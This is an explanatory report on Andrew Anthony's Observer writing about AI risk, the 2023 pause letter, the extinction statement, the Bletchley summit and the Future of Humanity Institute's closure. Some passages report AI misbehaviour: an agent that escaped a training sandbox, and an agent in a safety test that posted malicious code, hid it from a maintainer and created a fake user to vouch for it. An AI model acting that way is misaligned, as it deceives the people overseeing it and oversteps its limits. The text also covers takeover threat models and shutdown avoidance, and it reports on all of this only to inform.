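# Andrew Anthony's Observer features on AI after ChatGPT

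## Andrew Anthony and the record of his writing on AI

Andrew Anthony is a British journalist who has written for the Guardian since 1990. Much of his work is long features and interviews for the Observer, a Sunday newspaper that had the same owner as the Guardian until 2025. He has written about football, crime, politics and books. A few of his pieces concern the people who think hardest about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI).

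Newspapers began to cover those dangers routinely after November 2022, when the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that writes fluent prose on request. Within a year, thousands of people had signed a public letter asking for a pause in AI training, and the British government had hosted an international summit on AI risk.

Anthony's Observer articles from this period are on the Guardian's website, but this account does not use their text. It relies on publishers' biographies, reporting about the newspaper, and other writers' citations of his work. These sources can show that an article exists and when it appeared, but not what Anthony thinks about AI.

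### A generalist's career

Penguin's *Andrew Anthony*, a short publisher's biography, describes him as a feature writer and investigative journalist who has written for the Observer since 1993. It lists his subjects as politics, crime, sport, literature, television and popular culture, and his other outlets as the Guardian, Vogue and the Saturday Telegraph. His award nominations include one as a feature writer, in 2000, and one as a sports writer, in 2003. Technology is not among the listed subjects, but little can be concluded from its absence, because the latest event in the biography is the 2003 nomination and the text may well be some twenty years old.

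His first book, *On Penalties* (2000), is about the penalty kick in football and England's long record of missing penalties. According to Penguin's description, Anthony argues that scoring from the spot is an art that takes technique and nerve, rejecting the common view that a shoot-out is a lottery. The publisher's page quotes the Observer, his own newspaper, praising the book as narrative journalism.

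The second book, *The Fall-Out: How a Guilty Liberal Lost His Innocence* (2007), is a political polemic with a good deal of autobiography. Penguin's *The Fallout* (the publisher now drops the hyphen) places Anthony comfortably inside the liberal left media in 2001. After the attacks of 11 September, he noticed that many friends and colleagues seemed keener to understand the perpetrators than to support the victims, and he began to question the assumptions he had shared with them. He writes that he had absorbed a liberalism that was "passive, defeatist, guilt-ridden". Ahmed Iqbal, reviewing the book for the Independent, thought the chapter titles (Shock, Shame, Anger, Denial and Guilt) might have come from a popular psychology textbook, and pointed out that Anthony's disillusionment with multiculturalism began well before the attacks.

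Readers can infer very little from *The Fall-Out* about how Andrew Anthony would treat a circle of high-minded Oxford philosophers worried about the end of the world. The book is about terrorism and the left, and it came out fifteen years before ChatGPT.

Anthony has also worked as UK correspondent for the New Zealand Listener, a current affairs magazine. His NZ Herald contributor page, *Andrew Anthony*, lists two articles, one on an abuse scandal in the Church of England and one on how Mohamed Al Fayed, the former head of Harrods, got away with abuse for so long. Neither is about AI, but both show the kind of work he does, which is to take a story that news reporters have already broken and ask how it came about.

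### What a feature is

British newspapers separate several kinds of article that can look alike on a screen, and the differences affect what anyone can infer from them.

A news report tells readers what has happened. It puts the most important fact first, attributes claims to whoever made them, and leaves out the reporter's opinions. A column, by contrast, is a regular slot in which a writer argues, and readers come to it for the writer's view.

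A feature falls between the two. It is longer than a news report and usually takes more time to produce. The writer may visit a place, talk to people who disagree with one another, go over the history, and arrange the material in whatever order makes the best story. Writers can state their opinions openly or convey them less directly by choosing whom to quote and whom to quote last. An interview is a feature that focuses on one person, often someone with a new book. Most of the claims are the interviewee's, though the writer picks the questions and decides which answers to print.

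The Observer's current website keeps roughly these divisions. Its menu has a News section and a separate Ideas section for columnists, opinion, profiles, letters and obituaries. "Features" is a looser label. The Observer also applies it to *Every postcard tells a story* (2026), for which Julian Barnes, Ali Smith and other authors wrote miniature stories on the backs of vintage postcards.

Interviewing someone who fears AI, or someone who wants to protect people not yet born, doesn't show whether Anthony agreed with them. A column's title might be enough to show the writer's opinion, but for an interview or a feature the reader needs the text. The headline is a poor substitute because sub-editors write the headlines on most British newspapers.

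### The Observer changes hands

The Observer dates from 1791 and is the world's oldest Sunday newspaper. Guardian Media Group, the Guardian's publisher, bought it in 1993, according to ABC News' *Guardian Media Group in talks to sell the Observer newspaper to Tortoise*. The prospective buyer, Tortoise Media, was a "slow news" company that James Harding, a former editor of The Times and BBC news executive, founded in 2019 with Matthew Barzun, a former American ambassador to Britain.

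Many of the group's journalists opposed the sale and went on strike for 48 hours in December 2024, according to ABC News' *World's oldest Sunday newspaper, the UK's Observer, sold*, but the sale went ahead. Tobitt (2024), in *Tortoise-Observer deal signed and Lucy Rock named print editor*, reported the signing that month and later corrected the report to say that the two sides had signed a binding purchase agreement, not just the statement of intent described in earlier accounts. Tortoise planned its first edition for the following spring, and the Observer left Guardian ownership in 2025.

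The Observer and its former owner kept financial ties after the sale. City AM's *Tortoise Media acquires Observer newspaper as deal finalised* reports that the Scott Trust, which owns Guardian Media Group, took a nine per cent stake in Tortoise, and Tortoise agreed to pay the group for printing, distribution and marketing for five years.

Anthony's work is split between two archives. Until 2025 the Observer's journalism appeared on the Guardian's website, so citations often credit Observer articles to the Guardian. Since 2025 the Observer has published on its own site.

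### Two terms

*Generative AI* means AI systems, such as the familiar ChatGPT, that produce text, images or other material on request. The AI that most people encountered before it, usually without noticing, sorted and ranked things, as a spam filter does with email. Worries about machine-made misinformation, or about software replacing copywriters and illustrators, are largely about generative AI.

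An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's prospects. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term its standard definition in a 2002 paper. Under this definition, a war that killed a hundred million people would not count if civilisation recovered, but a future in which nobody died early might count if something permanently shut humanity out of most of what it could have become. In 2003, Bostrom argued that even a failure to settle space could be a loss on this scale.

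The definition does not mention AI, and asteroids, supervolcanoes, engineered pandemics and nuclear war could all meet it. Bostrom and his colleagues came to think that the natural dangers were comparatively small and that the largest would come from future technology, above all advanced AI.

An article can discuss generative AI without discussing the risk of human extinction, and vice versa. A chatbot that invents a court case is a problem of generative AI, but it doesn't threaten human survival. The extinction argument concerns systems capable enough to escape human control, whatever they produce.

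### The confirmed pieces

Three articles by Anthony bear on the subject:

- An interview with the physicist Max Tegmark, 2017.
- An interview with the philosopher William MacAskill, 21 August 2022, under a headline beginning "There are 80 trillion people yet to come".
- "'Eugenics on steroids': the toxic and contested legacy of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute", a feature, 28 April 2024.

Independent citations give the exact dates of the second and third. Both are Sundays, which fits the Observer's Sunday publication, although the citation for the MacAskill interview credits the Guardian. Only the year is firm for the Tegmark interview.

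Tegmark, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, began as a cosmologist and moved towards AI. Anthony interviewed him in the year Tegmark published *Life 3.0*, a book of scenarios for a world with advanced AI. Tegmark also co-founded and leads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology. The institute published the 2023 letter calling for a pause, so Anthony had met a central figure in the later argument more than five years before it reached the front pages.

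MacAskill's link to AI is less direct. He helped to start effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good. His 2022 book *What We Owe the Future* argues for longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. It argues that future people count morally as much as people alive today, that there could be an enormous number of them because humanity may last a very long time, and that their lives could go very well or very badly, depending partly on what people do now. The eighty trillion in Anthony's headline refers to the number of future people, and is about ten thousand for every person now living.

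Anyone who accepts all three steps has a strong reason to care about existential risks, which in this argument include AI. The third step is harder to accept than the first two, since a person can agree that future people matter and still doubt that anyone today knows how to help them.

Anthony's interview with MacAskill appeared in August 2022, so he could not have asked about the bankruptcy of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX or the release of ChatGPT, both of which came that November. MacAskill served on the team of a large charitable fund that FTX had paid for, and he and his colleagues resigned from it.

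Anthony's only confirmed piece on AI from the years after ChatGPT is the April 2024 feature. It is about the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), the Oxford research centre on existential risk that Bostrom directed, and it appeared twelve days after the university closed the centre.

### What is missing

Searches for this report did not confirm any feature by Anthony on the pause letter, the one-sentence statement about extinction that followed it in May 2023, or the Bletchley Park summit that November. Nor did they confirm any on job losses or misinformation. Five searches for his work on the Observer's new site found nothing on any subject.

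The searches could not reach his archive on the Guardian's website, which would hold anything he wrote for the Observer in 2023 and 2024. He may still have written features on all five subjects.

The way the three known articles were found is also biased. Two surfaced because reference works on MacAskill and on FHI cite them. A philosopher's biographer will cite an interview with the philosopher, but hardly anyone would have reason to cite a feature about illustrators losing commissions to an image generator, or about a school trying to cope with ChatGPT, however good it was. A search through citations will therefore tend to find Anthony's articles about prominent thinkers and their institutions, even if most of his work on AI was about something else.

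## The pause letter, the extinction statement and the Bletchley Park summit

In the thirteen months before Anthony's feature on the Future of Humanity Institute, the dangers of AI went from a concern of specialists to a matter for heads of government. His readers had seen this happen, whether or not he wrote about it at the time.

### A six-month pause

The pause letter is dated 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable model. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI labs to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Training is the stage at which a lab gives a model its abilities by running enormous amounts of text through it on thousands of chips, so the demand applied only to future systems and ChatGPT could have kept running.

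The signatories wanted a pause that outsiders could verify and covered every important developer. They said governments should impose one if the labs did not agree to it quickly. Labs and independent experts would use the time to write common safety rules, strict enough that any system that met them would be safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". The signatories also proposed a long list of work for policymakers, with no deadline, including new regulators, tracking of large stocks of computing power, watermarks for synthetic media and legal liability for harm.

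The pause letter gave its reasons as questions. Should people let machines flood information channels with propaganda and untruth? Should they automate every job, even the fulfilling ones? Should they build nonhuman minds that might one day replace them, and risk losing control of civilisation? The letter based one demand on both everyday worries about generative AI and an existential risk, so people could sign it for quite different reasons. The signatories include Daron Acemoglu, an economist who studies automation, and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that worries about superhuman AI.

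By 5 May the Future of Life Institute had counted 27,565 signatures on the letter. The best-known names were Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award (computing's highest honour); Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook; Elon Musk; the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak; and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Tegmark signed too. The letter's footnotes cite his *Life 3.0* and a book by Nick Bostrom, whose Oxford institute had done much to spread the concern. Three researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI lab, were among the prominent signatories, but the heads of the leading labs were not.

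No leading lab stopped training. Musk announced a new AI company, xAI, in July, when the pause he had endorsed would still have been in effect.

The signatories quoted OpenAI's own statement that labs might at some point need to agree on limits to the growth of computing power for new models, and answered that the point had come. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that more than three and a half years later, on 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called for labs to agree how far superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) may exceed people. A lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before it passed each threshold, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Altman and Brockman suggested using perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text,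 as the measure. Lower scores are better, and a model gets a low score by giving a high probability to the word that actually comes next.

A shared measure would fix one weakness of the 2023 letter, whose signatories gave no way to tell whether a system was more powerful than GPT-4. But Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should sit, who would check on the labs, or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. According to Constantin, they also wrote that OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, "at a real competitive cost", after an AI agent escaped from a training sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. The 2023 signatories had wanted every company to pause before an accident happened. OpenAI's complaint about losing ground to competitors suggests why the signatories had insisted on including everybody.

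### Jobs and misinformation

Some figures now bear on the letter's question about jobs, at least for the United States. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, describe a report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo. The researchers projected the 2005 to 2019 growth in white-collar employment to the present. On that trend the country would have about 33.4 million white-collar jobs, but it has about 31.9 million, a shortfall of 1.5 million, or roughly 4.5 per cent. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, the month after the pause letter, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. Employers mostly held back on hiring rather than laying people off.

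It is unclear how much of the gap is due to AI. The gap is measured from an extended trend line, so it includes the effect of everything since 2019, and the researchers themselves mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom. A comparison between industries gives better evidence. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings in the year to June 2026 was 3 to 8 per cent below its average for 2021 to 2026, while across the broader economy it barely moved. Interest rates affect the whole economy, so they can't easily explain that difference. The hiring boom might explain it if the industries that took up AI were also the ones that had hired too many beginners.

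*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a working paper from the US Census Bureau, has similar findings. New graduates whose degree subjects were most exposed to AI saw initial employment fall by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13 per cent, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors. These losses are serious for the graduates affected but far short of the automation of every job. Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to three Democratic presidents, wants governments to act before that gets closer. Irwin and Brown report that he would spend some of the gains from AI on creating jobs in caregiving, education and public services rather than on compensating people for lost jobs.

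The fear of misinformation is harder to follow through to 2026. Goudarzi (2023), writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, put the spread of false information first among the concerns that had grown since ChatGPT's release. The chatbots of the time often made errors in an authoritative tone, so they could mislead people unintentionally. Peta Masters, one of the academics in King's College London's *King's researchers comment on the outcomes of the UK AI Safety Summit* (2023), called misinformation and disinformation, "whether intentional or accidental", the biggest current threat from AI. Both gave informed opinions in ChatGPT's first year, but neither had a count of people who believed a machine-made falsehood or voted differently because of one, so their remarks cannot settle how far the fear has since come true.

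### Twenty-two words about extinction

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a much shorter signed text. The *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence of 22 words, says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The organisers wrote in a preamble that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that they wanted experts who did worry to see how many others agreed with them.

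This time the heads of the labs signed. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic as signatories, along with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI. Leaders of Meta, Facebook's owner, did not sign. Bengio and Russell had already signed the pause letter. Unlike that letter, the statement asks for no specific action, so a chief executive could sign it and continue training larger models.

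Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) replied the same day in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, which defines a global priority as a problem that is both important and urgent. They grant that some future system might go rogue, but argue that a reckless or malicious person will be able to do terrible harm with a machine's help long before a machine can do it alone. Judging from history, they think the greatest danger comes from the people who control a technology and use it to gather wealth and power. The executives who had signed were unusually well placed to do that, and the regulations they were proposing would strengthen their position.

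Lazar and colleagues also argue that if existing AI systems, or their immediate successors, might kill everyone, the executives who signed ought to shut their data centres and hand everything over to governments. If such systems are still some way off, the harms AI is already doing should come first. Lazar and colleagues thought most signatories believed the danger was some way off.

The dilemma is awkward for the executives, but it isn't conclusive, because a distant danger can need early work if the work takes long enough. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, made roughly this point in the press release, recalling that pandemics had not been on the public's mind before COVID-19. He also listed misinformation and malicious use as immediate risks to address at the same time. The argument about power is stronger, because a company can profit from warning of extinction whether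 or not AI could ever cause it.

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, was ruder. Goudarzi quotes her comparing the signatories to people who shout about a monster to distract everyone from what they are doing, which in her view included data theft and the pollution of public information. Two months earlier, the pause letter had cited one of her papers in its first footnote as evidence that AI posed profound risks.

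In November 2026, Paul Christiano, who pioneered the technique of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers, gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto. According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he began by telling the audience that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. By a takeover he meant that AI systems would pursue their own goals and run the world as humans do now, and that anyone who tried to stop them would be as helpless as a private citizen taking on the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die. Even if nobody did, a lasting takeover would count as an existential risk under Bostrom's definition.

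Christiano's reason is that training rewards a model for scoring well, which is not the same as helping people, and that models are learning to game the scoring. Field (2026) recounts his example in *'Sock puppets'*. In a test by Britain's AI Security Institute, an agent running on Claude, Anthropic's model, posted malicious code on the software-sharing site GitHub to complete a task. When the code's human maintainer got in the way, the agent hid what it had done and created a second agent to pose as an ordinary user and vouch for the request. The case illustrates the kind of behaviour Christiano has in mind, though one case can't support a probability estimate.

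*OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Christiano, on a podcast published on 16 November, put the risk of a takeover over the next year nearer 10 per cent than 1 per cent. He sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he said he was speaking as a private citizen. If he is anywhere near right, the assumption that let Lazar and colleagues rank extinction lower in 2023 no longer holds, and their question about the data centres becomes more pressing.

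Christiano's answer to that question is a partial shutdown, in which developers stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft. Patel (2026) sets out the reasoning in *Paul Christiano*, the page for the podcast interview. A lab might see its models going wrong and decide to slow down. But if China has already stolen the models and methods, it can race ahead, and stopping becomes too risky for the lab. A pause for safety is therefore worth little without security. Christiano told Patel that the security work would take months, possibly a year, and conceded that few people share his view.

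### Bletchley Park

On 1 and 2 November 2023, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where Alan Turing and others broke German codes during the Second World War. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) puts the attendance at about 150 ministers, company leaders, academics and people from civil society. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed to the Bletchley Declaration.

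*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, is mostly about *frontier AI*, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. The attending governments accepted that such systems could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", through deliberate misuse or because people lose control of them. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and noted that frontier AI might amplify disinformation. The Declaration does not use the word "extinction", and it mentions employment only once, in a list of fields where AI is already in use.

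The governments made modest commitments. They would identify shared risks and build a common scientific understanding of them. Each would develop its own policies, which could differ between countries, along with tools for safety testing and more public-sector expertise. They would also support an international network of research on frontier safety and meet again in 2024. No government accepted a limit on what anyone could build. The governments said developers of frontier systems had a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, but only encouraged them to be open about how they planned to meet it.

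The summit also had more concrete results. A smaller group of countries agreed with the companies that governments would test new models before release. Britain launched an AI Safety Institute to do such testing and commissioned Bengio to chair a report on the state of the science. The UK government also recorded that participants expected considerably more powerful models the following year. The six-month pause proposed in the letter would have ended in September, so this expectation suggests that the letter had done little to slow development.

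Several academics thought the summit had done well. In the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts comment on the outcomes*, Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance initiative there, praised the new institute, compared Bengio's report to the work of the UN's climate panel, and gave Britain credit for bringing China in. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre who attended the first day, made the case at greater length in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*. He argued that governments had held no such meeting when the internet was young, that people suffer cyberattacks every day as a result, and that the alternative to Bletchley was no summit at all.

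Others at Oxford thought the summit had overlooked harms people were already suffering. Brent Mittelstadt, director of research at the Oxford Internet Institute, told the University of Oxford that researchers had spent a decade working out remedies for the known risks of AI, and that the summit had in effect ignored them by defining safety narrowly around existential risk, cybersecurity and terrorism. Lulu Shi pointed to surveillance that punishes people who are already marginalised. The philosopher Carissa Véliz thought that agreeing AI is risky was no progress, because everyone already knew it. Juan Grigera of King's College London complained that the organisers had left out the workers and communities that AI affects most.

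John Tasioulas, who directs Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, read the Declaration in almost the opposite way from Mittelstadt. He thought it stretched "safety" to cover nearly every value, including human rights and sustainable development. The text partly supports both readings. The governments called fairness, privacy and bias "critically important", along with much else, but the joint work they listed was about frontier AI. Mittelstadt's complaint is fair if we judge the Declaration by what governments promised to work on, though the UK government recorded many participants as saying that present and future risks needed equal urgency.

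Martin defended the summit but had some sympathy with this complaint. He described a polite but basic disagreement at Bletchley between people who feared extinction, optimists such as the Meta delegation, and people like himself who saw a series of separate, manageable problems. He wrote for the Blavatnik School of Government that even the optimists would concede that somebody should monitor existential risk. The dispute was over how to divide limited effort. He recalled that governments had once prepared for a "cyber Pearl Harbor" that never came, while neglecting the ordinary software flaws that let criminals steal data on an industrial scale.

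The comparison is a useful warning, but at least one product of the summit has served both sides. Christiano's example of the lying agent came from a test by Britain's AI Safety Institute, which the government renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025. The test provided evidence about an existing model, and Christiano used it to argue about a possible future takeover.

The boldest ideas at Bletchley were not part of any agreement. According to the UK government, participants suggested that voluntary commitments would eventually need the force of law, and that models above a certain level of capability might have to pass through "gates", where their developers would have to prove them safe before release. They left these ideas for later summits in South Korea and France. Altman and Brockman's thresholds of November 2026 are essentially the same idea, but the two men want the labs to agree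 on them and have not said who would decide whether a model passes.

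## The 2024 feature on Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute

Anthony's feature appeared on 28 April 2024, just after Oxford had closed Nick Bostrom's institute. The institute had studied the risks of AI for years. Governments had begun to take up the subject too, and the Bletchley summit had taken place less than six months earlier. The charge of "eugenics on steroids" is in quotation marks in the title, so the phrase was someone else's. Independent articles on the closure don't describe Anthony's argument or show whether he agreed with the charge.

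The feature is easily confused with an earlier Guardian news report on the closure. The journalist Tom Ough (2025) gives that report's headline as "Oxford shuts down institute run by Elon Musk-backed philosopher" in *The Misfit Prodigy*, a chapter of his book about people who study catastrophes. *End of the Future of Humanity*, a hostile piece from the Center for Genetics and Society, an American group wary of human genetic engineering, recommends a "Guardian obituary" of the institute. The piece came out the week after the closure, so it probably refers to the news report. Some effective altruists complained online that Anthony's feature itself was unfair.

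### A three-year project

Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in 2005 with a small part of a gift to Oxford from James Martin, an IT entrepreneur. Ough writes in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* (2024) that Martin gave more than £70 million, the university's biggest donation at the time. FHI's share was enough to pay a few people for three years. Bostrom wanted polymaths, and he freed them from teaching and, increasingly, from the pressure to publish in the usual journals. He recruited Anders Sandberg, a computational neuroscientist, early on. Bostrom and Sandberg were both transhumanists, people who want to use technology to radically improve human bodies, minds and lifespans.

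According to the institute's final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), its first major project was an EU-funded study of the ethics of enhancing human thinking. The researchers began to wind that work down around 2010 because the academic debate had settled into fixed positions, and global catastrophes and AI looked more urgent.

AI came to dominate FHI's work partly by accident. In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risk, and its chapter on AI grew into a book of its own, *Superintelligence* (2014). Two ideas from FHI's work in those years are still central to the debate about AI. The orthogonality thesis is that a system can be extremely intelligent and have almost any goal, so intelligence doesn't guarantee decency. The instrumental convergence thesis is that systems with very different goals have reason to take the same intermediate steps, such as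 gathering resources and preventing anyone from switching them off. Bostrom's best-known thought experiment combines the two. Someone tells a machine to increase a factory's output of paperclips, and the machine, without any ill will, turns the Earth and then a growing part of space into paperclip factories.

Bill Gates and Elon Musk recommended the book. Sam Altman, before he ran OpenAI, said he had seen nothing better on the dangers of AI. A United Nations committee heard a briefing from Bostrom in October 2015. His colleagues surveyed AI researchers about when they expected machines to match people. They also modelled a race between AI projects and found that a winner-takes-all prize can tempt competitors to skimp on safety. In 2017 FHI started a programme on AI governance, which left Oxford four years later to become the independent Centre for the Governance of AI. Ough adds that Paul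 Christiano, who gave the 2026 warning of a takeover, spent time at FHI early in his career.

Some of FHI's influence may have been in a direction its staff didn't want. Ough suggests that Altman might have been less aware of the power of advanced AI if Bostrom had described it less vividly. Bostrom said it was too early to tell whether FHI had been a success.

Musk was not FHI's main backer, despite the headline. He gave £1 million in 2015, according to *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University*, a report in the student newspaper Cherwell. Sandberg records a grant of £13.3 million in 2018 from Open Philanthropy, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It was the largest donation the Faculty of Philosophy had ever received, and FHI never managed to spend much of it.

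### Effective altruism and longtermism

Toby Ord, one of FHI's philosophers, contributed a good deal to effective altruism. He had read Peter Singer's argument that anyone willing to ruin a coat to save a drowning child should also spend the price of the coat to save a child far away. Most people agree that they should ruin the coat but become evasive about giving the money. Ord pledged to give away everything he earned above a modest allowance. In 2009 he met William MacAskill, who helped him start a charity whose members give 10 per cent of their income.

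The "effective" in effective altruism comes from comparing results. In an early paper on health programmes in poor countries, Ord found that the good a given sum could do varied by many orders of magnitude. A donor who chose carelessly could easily lose 99 per cent of the benefit. The movement's first concern was poverty, and this reasoning doesn't depend on any view about AI or the far future.

Much of the arithmetic behind longtermists' concern for future people comes from "Astronomical Waste", Bostrom's 2003 paper on settling space. He assumes, as utilitarians do, that value adds up across lives. A civilisation spread over many galaxies could contain so many happy people that each century of delay in settling them would mean that an enormous number of those people never live, which looks like a reason to hurry.

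The conclusion changes once the risk of extinction is included. If the usable future lasts a billion years, a delay of ten million years would use up about 1 per cent of it, whereas extinction would eliminate all of it. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is therefore worth roughly as much as avoiding the ten-million-year delay, so a utilitarian should put safety well ahead of speed. As Ord and other effective altruists came to accept arguments of this kind, much of the movement's money and talent went to work on AI and pandemics.

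### Why Oxford closed the institute

In its closing statement, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" within the Faculty of Philosophy. The faculty froze FHI's hiring and fundraising in 2020, decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts, and closed the institute on 16 April 2024. Sandberg calls this a "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". One administrator invented a unit of work called the Oxford, equal to reading and writing 308 emails, the number needed to get one small grant into FHI's account after the donor and the university had approved it.

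Some of the delays had consequences outside Oxford. During the first wave of COVID-19, FHI researcher Jan Kulveit led a forecasting project. He wanted to extend it to warn the whole world about a second wave, and had an offer of money to do so. Ough reports that the university found the grant too difficult to accept, partly because it would have paid for outside software engineers, and the extension never happened.

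FHI was also difficult to work with. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who used to run its administration, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Staff used Gmail instead of Outlook, as they were supposed to, and didn't do risk assessments before travelling. They bought a SIM card for a visitor and forgot to cancel it, leaving the faculty to pay the bill. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who led FHI's programme for young researchers, resigned in August 2021. In his resignation letter, he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but described him as a bad delegator who put his own research ahead of relations with the university. Sandberg concedes much of this in a section on the institute's failures, where he writes that FHI neglected university politics and several times misjudged how its messages would be received.

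FHI and the faculty also had a deeper mismatch in what they valued. Niel Bowerman, a former FHI assistant director, told Ough that the faculty wanted well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI wanted "cool ideas that could improve the world". *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)* quotes an account that is kinder to both sides, comparing FHI to a colourful fish that had outgrown its hole in a coral reef and could not enlarge it without upsetting the neighbours.

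The university has said very little about the closure. Its spokesperson told Cherwell that closing FHI had been a "difficult decision" and thanked the researchers for an important contribution. When Ough sent detailed questions, the university replied with a statement about regularly reviewing the best structures for research. According to Bostrom, the university told him privately that it lacked the "operational bandwidth" to manage the institute.

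Critics suspected that scandal had contributed to the closure. The Center for Genetics and Society pointed to the disgrace of Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX and a prominent supporter of effective altruism. BioEdge's *Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute shuts its doors*, a commentary from a bioethics site, mentioned both his fraud and a racist email that Bostrom had written in the 1990s. Neither can have started the institute's troubles, because FTX collapsed in November 2022 and the email became public in January 2023, more than two years after the hiring freeze. They might still have helped to close an institute that was already failing. Bostrom says that when he asked whether the email had played a part, the university told him it had not, and Oxford has not contradicted him.

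Hostility to longtermism doesn't explain the closure well either. The Global Priorities Institute (GPI), which employed MacAskill and worked on similar questions in the same faculty, stayed open after FHI closed. Ough describes GPI as less zany and easier for other academics to understand.

However, nearly all the detail comes from FHI's side. Sandberg warns that his history is neither complete nor unbiased. Ough interviewed many former staff, but the head of the faculty declined to talk to him. FHI's website now recommends both of Ough's accounts. They describe the quarrel convincingly but give much less detail about the faculty's reasons for ending it.

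### The eugenics charge

The phrase "eugenics on steroids" in Anthony's title comes from Émile Torres, a philosopher who identified as a longtermist until about 2019. Torres used it to describe longtermism in *Nick Bostrom, Longtermism, and the Eternal Return of Eugenics*, a January 2023 Truthdig essay. By the time FHI closed, Cherwell was reporting the phrase as a verdict on the institute's work, and Anthony's title also pairs it with FHI. Torres was criticising a philosophy, but people at FHI also studied insurance models and the chances of alien life.

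Torres wrote the essay soon after Bostrom's old email came out. In 1996 Bostrom, then 23, told a transhumanist mailing list that he believed black people were less intelligent than white people, and used a racial slur to illustrate how most listeners would take the remark. He says he apologised within a day. When he learned in January 2023 that Torres had found the email, he published it himself with the words "I completely repudiate this disgusting email". He blamed unequal education, nutrition and healthcare for some differences in cognitive capacity, but left the question of genetic causes to people who knew more about it.

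Torres took that last remark as a refusal to withdraw the original claim. Oxford suspended Bostrom, investigated, and told him in August 2023 that it did not consider him a racist and thought his apology sincere. The finding counts in his favour, but it doesn't make the apology a good one. One former colleague described the apology to Ough as "insensitive".

Torres's case draws on published work as well as the email. Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks includes "dysgenic pressures", the possibility that less intellectually gifted people will have more children and gradually lower human intelligence. This sounds worse out of context, because Bostrom also said that IQ scores had been rising and that evolution was too slow for the effect to matter before technology overtook it. A 2017 chapter by Bostrom and Sandberg is harder to excuse, because it cites three papers from the 1970s and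 1980s for the claim that IQ and fertility are negatively correlated, and one of them compared the test scores and family sizes of white and non-white Americans.

In a 2014 paper, Bostrom and Carl Shulman calculated how much parents could raise their children's intelligence by choosing among embryos. According to Truthdig's account of the paper, repeating the selection over ten generations of embryos in the laboratory might add as many as 130 IQ points. The Future of Humanity Institute lists the paper among its key papers, so the interest in selecting genes for intelligence outlasted the enhancement programme.

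Other parts of the essay are weaker. Torres discusses people outside FHI at length, such as the podcaster Sam Harris, and treats appearing on his show as evidence of shared views about race. Torres also traces transhumanism to Julian Huxley, a biologist who was president of the British Eugenics Society. But ideas can outgrow their origins. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also developed the statistical idea of correlation, which researchers still use.

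Much of the remaining disagreement is about what made eugenics wrong. Twentieth-century eugenicists wanted to improve the human stock and persuaded governments to act. California alone sterilised about 20,000 people against their will between 1909 and 1979. Transhumanists generally want individuals to choose enhancement for themselves or their children, and a text that Bostrom mostly wrote for the World Transhumanist Association condemns both the coercion and the assumptions about race and class. If those were what made eugenics wrong, FHI's work was different, but anyone who thinks it wrong to rank human beings by intelligence and select for more of it will see a resemblance.

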